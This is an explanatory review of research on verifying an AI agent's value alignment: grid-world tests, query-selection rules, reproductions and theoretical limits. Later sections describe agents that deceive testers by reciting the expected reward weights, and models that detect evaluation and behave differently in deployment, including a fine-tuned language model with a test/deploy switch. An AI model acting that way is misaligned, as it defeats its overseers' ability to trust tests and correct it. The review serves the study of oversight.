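Passing the ARP test certifies a robot only for the environment in which the tester computed the feature counts. The robot with weights of (−2, −6) is exactly aligned on the six-cell grid, but it cuts through the grey cell when a third row makes the detour longer. Theorem 2 describes a test in two specially built environments. A robot that passes this test is ε-value aligned in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

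The environments follow a design that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used to learn an agent's reward function. They proved that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, changes nothing about an agent's behaviour in any environment. The tester can therefore rescale the human's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. (If episodes can end, "after the end" has to count as a state with its own reward, since adding a constant would otherwise change how attractive it is to finish.)

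In the test environments, the robot can never leave the human's best and worst states. In every other state, it can either stay forever or gamble, moving to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. A rational robot stays if it values the state at more than p, on a scale where the human's worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

The tester sets p slightly below the human's reward for the state in one environment, and slightly above it in the other. An aligned answer is to stay when p is low and gamble when p is high. The size of the gap on each side is

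ε(1 − γ)/2

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.4, this is 0.02. For a state worth 0.3 to the human, one environment offers a gamble with p = 0.28 and the other offers one with p = 0.32. If the robot stays at 0.28 and gambles at 0.32, its reward for that state must be between 0.28 and 0.32.

A robot that gives the right answers everywhere has a reward function within 0.02 of the human's in every state. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so any policy's return differs by at most 0.2 between the two reward functions. The robot might therefore overrate its own policy by 0.2 and underrate the human's best policy by 0.2, for a maximum loss of 0.4.

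Amin and Singh's learner needs more environments because it has to search. It finds the agent's best and worst states through a knockout tournament of pairwise choices, then runs a binary search on p for all the other states at once. The number of environments grows with log(n/ε) for n states, where ε here is the precision of the learned rewards. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.02, that is about 25. A tester already knows what the robot's reward should be and only has to check on both sides of it, so two environments are enough for any number of states.

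### What the two-environment test requires

The tester learns a lot from just two queries, because each one returns the robot's whole policy for an environment. With 1,000 states, the two policies contain 1,996 choices between staying and gambling. A tester who could only watch the robot act would also have to start it in every state, because it never reaches the other states from the one it starts in.

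The tester must also be able to build any environment, including one in which a robot in any state can jump to the best or worst state with a chosen probability. Amin and Singh called such control unrealistic in their own setting. They also studied an experimenter limited to a fixed set of environments, and proved that choosing among them greedily takes only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy. In their simulations, the experimenter could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze where the largest reward was 10. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some state's reward by more than 5. Theorem 2 does not apply to a tester with such limited control.

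Failing the test does not prove a robot is misaligned. Suppose a robot values one state at 0.33 when the human values it at 0.3, and agrees with the human about all the others. It stays when p = 0.32, so it fails the test. An error of 0.03 in a single state can cause a loss of at most 0.03 per step, or 0.3 in total, which is within the tolerance of 0.4 in every environment.

The (−2, −6) robot fails too. If we count "after the end" as a state with a reward of 0, a white cell is worth 0.75 on the human's scale and 0.67 on the robot's, so the robot gambles when p = 0.73, where the human would not. The robot still behaves perfectly on the six-cell grid, so a tester who cares only about that environment would be rejecting a good robot.

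A robot with the same reward in every state is indifferent to all the choices and can pass by luck. If it flips a coin each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a test with five states besides the best and worst. If it breaks ties by a fixed rule that happens to match the right answers, it will pass every time, yet it could still do anything in another environment. Amin and Singh exempt such agents from their guarantee because an agent with no preferences may behave arbitrarily. This exemption is reasonable for someone trying to explain behaviour, but a tester cannot assume that the robot has preferences.

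Finally, the gap of ε(1 − γ)/2 shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. With ε still at 0.4, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the gap from 0.02 to 0.002, and an otherwise good robot could fail over a tiny difference in one state. The gap shrinks partly because ε stays fixed while the possible returns grow. The largest possible return rises from 10 to 100, so a loss of 0.4 falls from 4 per cent of that return to 0.4 per cent. If the tester keeps ε at 4 per cent of the largest possible return, the gap stays at 0.02.

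## Testing an agent whose values are hidden

The tests for exact alignment rely on a robot that can report its reward weights or say truthfully which of two paths it prefers, but many robots reveal only their actions. Brown and colleagues prove that if such a robot can have any policy at all, no finite number of observed actions can certify exact alignment.

Testing is difficult because a policy can choose randomly between actions in the same state. Suppose a robot takes the right action everywhere except in one state, where it makes a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time. It passes 100 queries in that state with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A tester needs 299 queries there to catch it with 95 per cent confidence, but a robot that errs 0.1 per cent of the time would still pass all 299 with probability 0.74. However many queries the tester uses, some misaligned robot will probably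 pass.

A tester who accepts small losses needs only finitely many queries. On the six-cell grid, with human weights of −1 for white and −4 for grey, the largest loss from a single mistake is 3.51. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that errs at most 1.4 per cent of the time in every cell therefore loses at most 0.014 × 3.51 × 10, or about 0.49. Catching a robot that errs more often than that in some cell, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 213 queries in each of the five cells, or 1,065 in all. However, a robot that errs 0.1 per cent of the time in every cell, which is well within the tolerance, would fail this test about two times in three because it would make at least one mistake.

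If the tester knows that the policy always takes the same action in a given state, one query per state is enough. That takes five queries on this grid but far too many in a large environment.

### Choosing which states to ask about

Brown and colleagues propose three rules for picking a small number of states. Under each rule, the robot passes if its action in every chosen state is optimal for the human.

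- **Critical states.** Ask wherever the best action beats the average action by more than a threshold t, according to the human's reward function.
- **SCOT.** Run the algorithm that chooses the most informative demonstrations, and ask about every state along those trajectories.
- **ARP.** Find the binding constraints of the aligned reward polytope (ARP), and ask about the states that produced them.

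The three rules choose quite different cells on the six-cell grid, here with t = 0.7:

| Cell | Lead of best action over average | Critical states | SCOT | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle (grey) | 1.96 | ask | | |
| Bottom middle | 1.20 | ask | ask | |
| Bottom left | 0.79 | ask | ask | ask |
| Bottom right | 0.64 | | ask | |
| Top right | 0.62 | | ask | ask |

The robot with weights of (−1, −2) goes wrong only in the top right corner. That corner has the smallest lead, so any threshold that excludes even one cell excludes it. Critical states are those where a careless action does a lot of harm, but a robot with slightly wrong values is more likely to choose wrongly where two good options are close in value.

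The ARP rule has a different weakness. Each constraint compares two actions assuming the robot will follow the human's policy afterwards, but an action query doesn't test what the robot would do after that action. The constraint that white cells must not be rewarding can come from any of the five cells. If the tester asks about the bottom left cell, a robot that likes white cells reveals this by refusing to end the episode. If the tester asks about the bottom right cell, all four moves keep that robot on white, so it picks the correct one a quarter of the time by chance.

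SCOT's extra queries give some protection against lucky guesses. A robot with weights of (0, −1) incurs no penalty for wandering on white forever. If it breaks ties at random, it passes the two ARP queries in the table with probability 1/12 and SCOT's four with probability 1/144.

Brown and colleagues compare the rules on an island grid, where the robot must reach a goal without entering the water. Two preference questions are enough. One checks that the robot prefers going to the goal over spending longer on land, and the other that it prefers crossing land over crossing water. The ARP rule tests the robot's actions in only two states. SCOT uses a trajectory that starts near the water and includes several redundant states, and the critical-state rule includes many more redundant questions.

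"Value Alignment Verification" also reports results on random grids with varying numbers of states and features. Checking the robot's weights directly and asking for its preferences both produced no errors. SCOT was nearly perfect. The ARP rule used fewer action queries but passed some misaligned robots. The critical-state tests got longer as the grid grew, because that rule evaluates each state separately and can include several states that test the same thing.

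The perfect scores show that the method works on robots that satisfy its assumptions. Ties between the human's optimal actions can in principle make the ARP test fail, but many ties on a grid are harmless. If two tied routes cross the same kinds of cells in the same order, they have the same feature counts, so the robot also values them equally.

### When the human cannot write down a reward

So far the human has had an explicit reward function. Most people have only implicit values, which show in their choices. Brown and colleagues build a test for this case in four steps:

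1. Ask the human to choose between pairs of trajectories. Each answer gives a half-space constraint on the reward weights.
2. Remove duplicate constraints.
3. Estimate the human's reward function from the answers, and drop any question where the estimated difference in value between the two trajectories is below ε.
4. Use linear programming to remove questions whose answers the others already imply.

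The tester then puts the remaining questions to the robot and passes it if it agrees with the human on all of them.

Step 3 removes close calls, where people are most likely to answer inconsistently and a disagreement matters least. But it does not guarantee that a robot's loss stays below ε. Suppose the pool for the six-cell grid contains only the two questions that verify alignment there, and ε = 1. The tester keeps the detour question, which has a gap of 1.31, but drops the question about bumping into the wall, which has a gap of 0.81. A robot that likes white cells now passes, and from the bottom left it can bump into the wall forever. The loss from each bump is small, but the discounted total is 8.1.

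### The driving simulation

Brown and colleagues tried this procedure in a driving simulator with continuous states, using a simulated human whose reward function they knew. They ran ten replications with up to 100 preferences each. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 preferences. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions.

In this experiment, a robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on more than 1,000 elicited questions. The six-question test therefore usefully predicted the result of a much longer test of the same kind. A robot that agrees on 1,000 randomly drawn questions probably disagrees on fewer than 0.3 per cent of all such questions. But the paper defines value alignment as low policy loss, which agreement measures imperfectly. A robot can drive almost perfectly despite disagreeing about a near tie, or drive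 badly after agreeing on every question because it finds a manoeuvre that none of the trajectories contained. Choosing the best tests also required the labels, which a tester would not have in practice.

The only experiment with real human preferences was a small pilot in which the authors used their own. Accuracy peaked at 72 per cent on a roughly balanced set of robots, where guessing would be right about half the time. The authors labelled each robot as aligned or misaligned after inspecting a single trajectory, which the paper calls "unjustified", so some of the errors may be in the labels. The pilot provides little evidence for or against using the verification procedure with human testers.

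### An independent reproduction

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch in Python over about two months, with help from the published code and the original authors. They spent the first month on the algorithms and heuristics for exact alignment, then added more actions, and rewards that are non-linear in the features.

*[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports high accuracy and low rates of false positives and false negatives with few questions. These results make a coding error an unlikely explanation for the original grid results and suggest that the method can handle somewhat richer problems. Its experiments cover only grid worlds, so they do not test the driving results or the pilot, where the original evidence is weakest.

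### Asking the agent to explain its reward

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes asking the agent why it assigns a state the reward it does. In its example, a car has learned from drivers who always stopped for people walking dogs. The data fit both a rule to stop for people with dogs and a rule to stop for people or dogs, but only the second protects a dog on its own. The agent reports how much each feature contributed to its reward for a state in the data. A low weight on "dogs" reveals the problem before the car meets a dog alone.

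A tester who rejects an explanation either supplies the correct one or chooses between the agent's alternatives, and the agent then updates its reward function. Mahmud and colleagues stress that the 2021 tests, by contrast, can detect a misaligned reward function but cannot repair it. They also object that those tests cannot verify performance in novel situations, which is fair criticism of the ARP test, but they overlook the two-environment test.

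One kind of explanation is the gradient of the reward, which measures how fast the reward changes with each feature. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals everything that a direct query for the weights would. Explanations offer more when the reward is non-linear and the importance of a feature depends on the state.

In five test domains, the method predicted rewards in unfamiliar states better than learning from ranked trajectories alone, and it usually led to safer behaviour. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a 2024 summary by the same three researchers, leaves formal guarantees to future work, including ones that allow for mistakes by the person judging the explanations.

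### Shared features, good planning and honest answers

A tester can draw conclusions about untested states from a short test only by making assumptions about the robot. The 2021 paper's strongest results assume shared features, rationality and truthful answers.

When the features differ, a misaligned robot can pass some of these tests, as a small change to the six-cell grid shows. Suppose the robot has the human's weights of (−1, −4), but the bottom right corner has a charging socket that the robot cares about and the human's features leave out. The robot's reward there is −0.1 instead of −1. It still prefers the detour to the grey route and going straight up from the bottom left, so it passes both preference questions. It also passes the ARP rule's two action queries. But when it reaches the socket, it stays there forever. If it starts in the top right corner, the human gets −10 instead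 of −4.10. The robot fails SCOT's queries because one of them tests what it does in the bottom right corner.

Brown and colleagues reply that the human and the robot can share learned features. This makes the assumption easier to meet when the same people build the robot and the test, but it doesn't show a tester whether somebody else's robot uses those features. The two-environment test avoids the problem by comparing rewards state by state, although the states must still distinguish everything that affects the robot's reward.

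The rationality assumption links a robot's values to its actions. A robot can report exactly the right weights and still drive badly because its planner is poor. Action queries reveal such mistakes only in the states they cover. The 2021 paper's approach is most convincing for a robot that plans explicitly with a known reward function, and less convincing for one whose policy came directly from training.

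The shortest tests depend most on the robot answering honestly. A robot that knows the human's weights can recite them and pass the one-query test, even if its own weights are different. Preference questions are no safer, because the robot can work out which answer the human wants. Watching the robot act makes deception harder, but only if the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

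### Models that can tell when they are being tested

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops that last condition. Its theorem assumes that a test records a finite set of interactions, that a model's policy can depend on signs that it is being tested, and that two possible models behave identically in everything the test records but differently elsewhere. The two models then have the same probability of producing any given test result, so no scoring rule can distinguish them.

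The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two models behave identically on the test, the test cannot distinguish them. How much this matters in practice depends on whether training produces such models and how well they can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility.

A second result in the paper is more useful for designing tests. Let I be the information, in nats, that a model's input carries about whether the model is being tested. Then the probability of any behaviour can differ between testing and deployment by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits how much a model can change its behaviour, but even a small difference could be serious if the behaviour is catastrophic.

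Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with two simulated agents crossing a lava bridge. One always avoided the lava, and the other took a risky shortcut when guardrails were scarce. Every test layout had visible guardrails, but only half the deployment layouts did. In 100,000 test episodes, the agents failed 0.009 and 0.008 per cent of the time, respectively. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other 48.4 per cent.

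The paper also reports fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. It printed the intended label for every new prompt when the instructions kept their original wording. When they were reworded, it printed the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of the cases. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a switch. But because the training was designed to produce it, and the switch depended heavily on exact wording, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such switches arise on their own or how robust they would be.

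In the 2021 paper's terms, "being tested" is a feature that the robot uses but the tester's list leaves out, like the charging socket. The argument is strong against treating good behaviour on a recognisable test as proof of good values. It does not apply to a tester who can read the reward function directly, and it weakens as the test becomes harder for the robot to recognise.

### How hard verification is for a computer

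Verifying alignment may be computationally hard even with full access to the system. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking whether an expressive policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment of its variables. An efficient way to check every policy would therefore also give an efficient way to check every formula, and none is known.

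This no longer assumes the small, fully known environment of the 2021 paper, where a tester can compute every state's value and check the robot's actions one by one. Yao extends the result to non-zero tolerances, but only those below the smallest possible non-zero error rate, so passing still requires zero errors. Random testing can check looser tolerances. About 300 random inputs can detect an error rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the policy is.

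Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system will seek out rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to require safety on the worst input, but the hardness result concerns the worst policy that anyone might have to verify, and developers can choose designs that are easier to check. The theorem does not imply Yao's broader conclusion that alignment through machine learning is a logical contradiction.

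*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that can run any program and rewrite themselves. Its argument rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system will stay safe after modifying itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though it may take too long in practice.

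The 2021 paper assumes such a fixed system, so the two do not conflict. Rice's theorem also rules out only a method that works for all programs, so proofs about particular programs remain possible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a similar qualification when reviewing this literature, which includes Agarwal's 2026 result that verification is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. These are worst-case results, and some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

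Self-modification is the more practical concern, because a robot that passes today may have different reward weights after its next round of training. The tester then has to retest it. On a problem as small as the six-cell grid, this takes two questions, provided the robot still shares the human's features and answers honestly.
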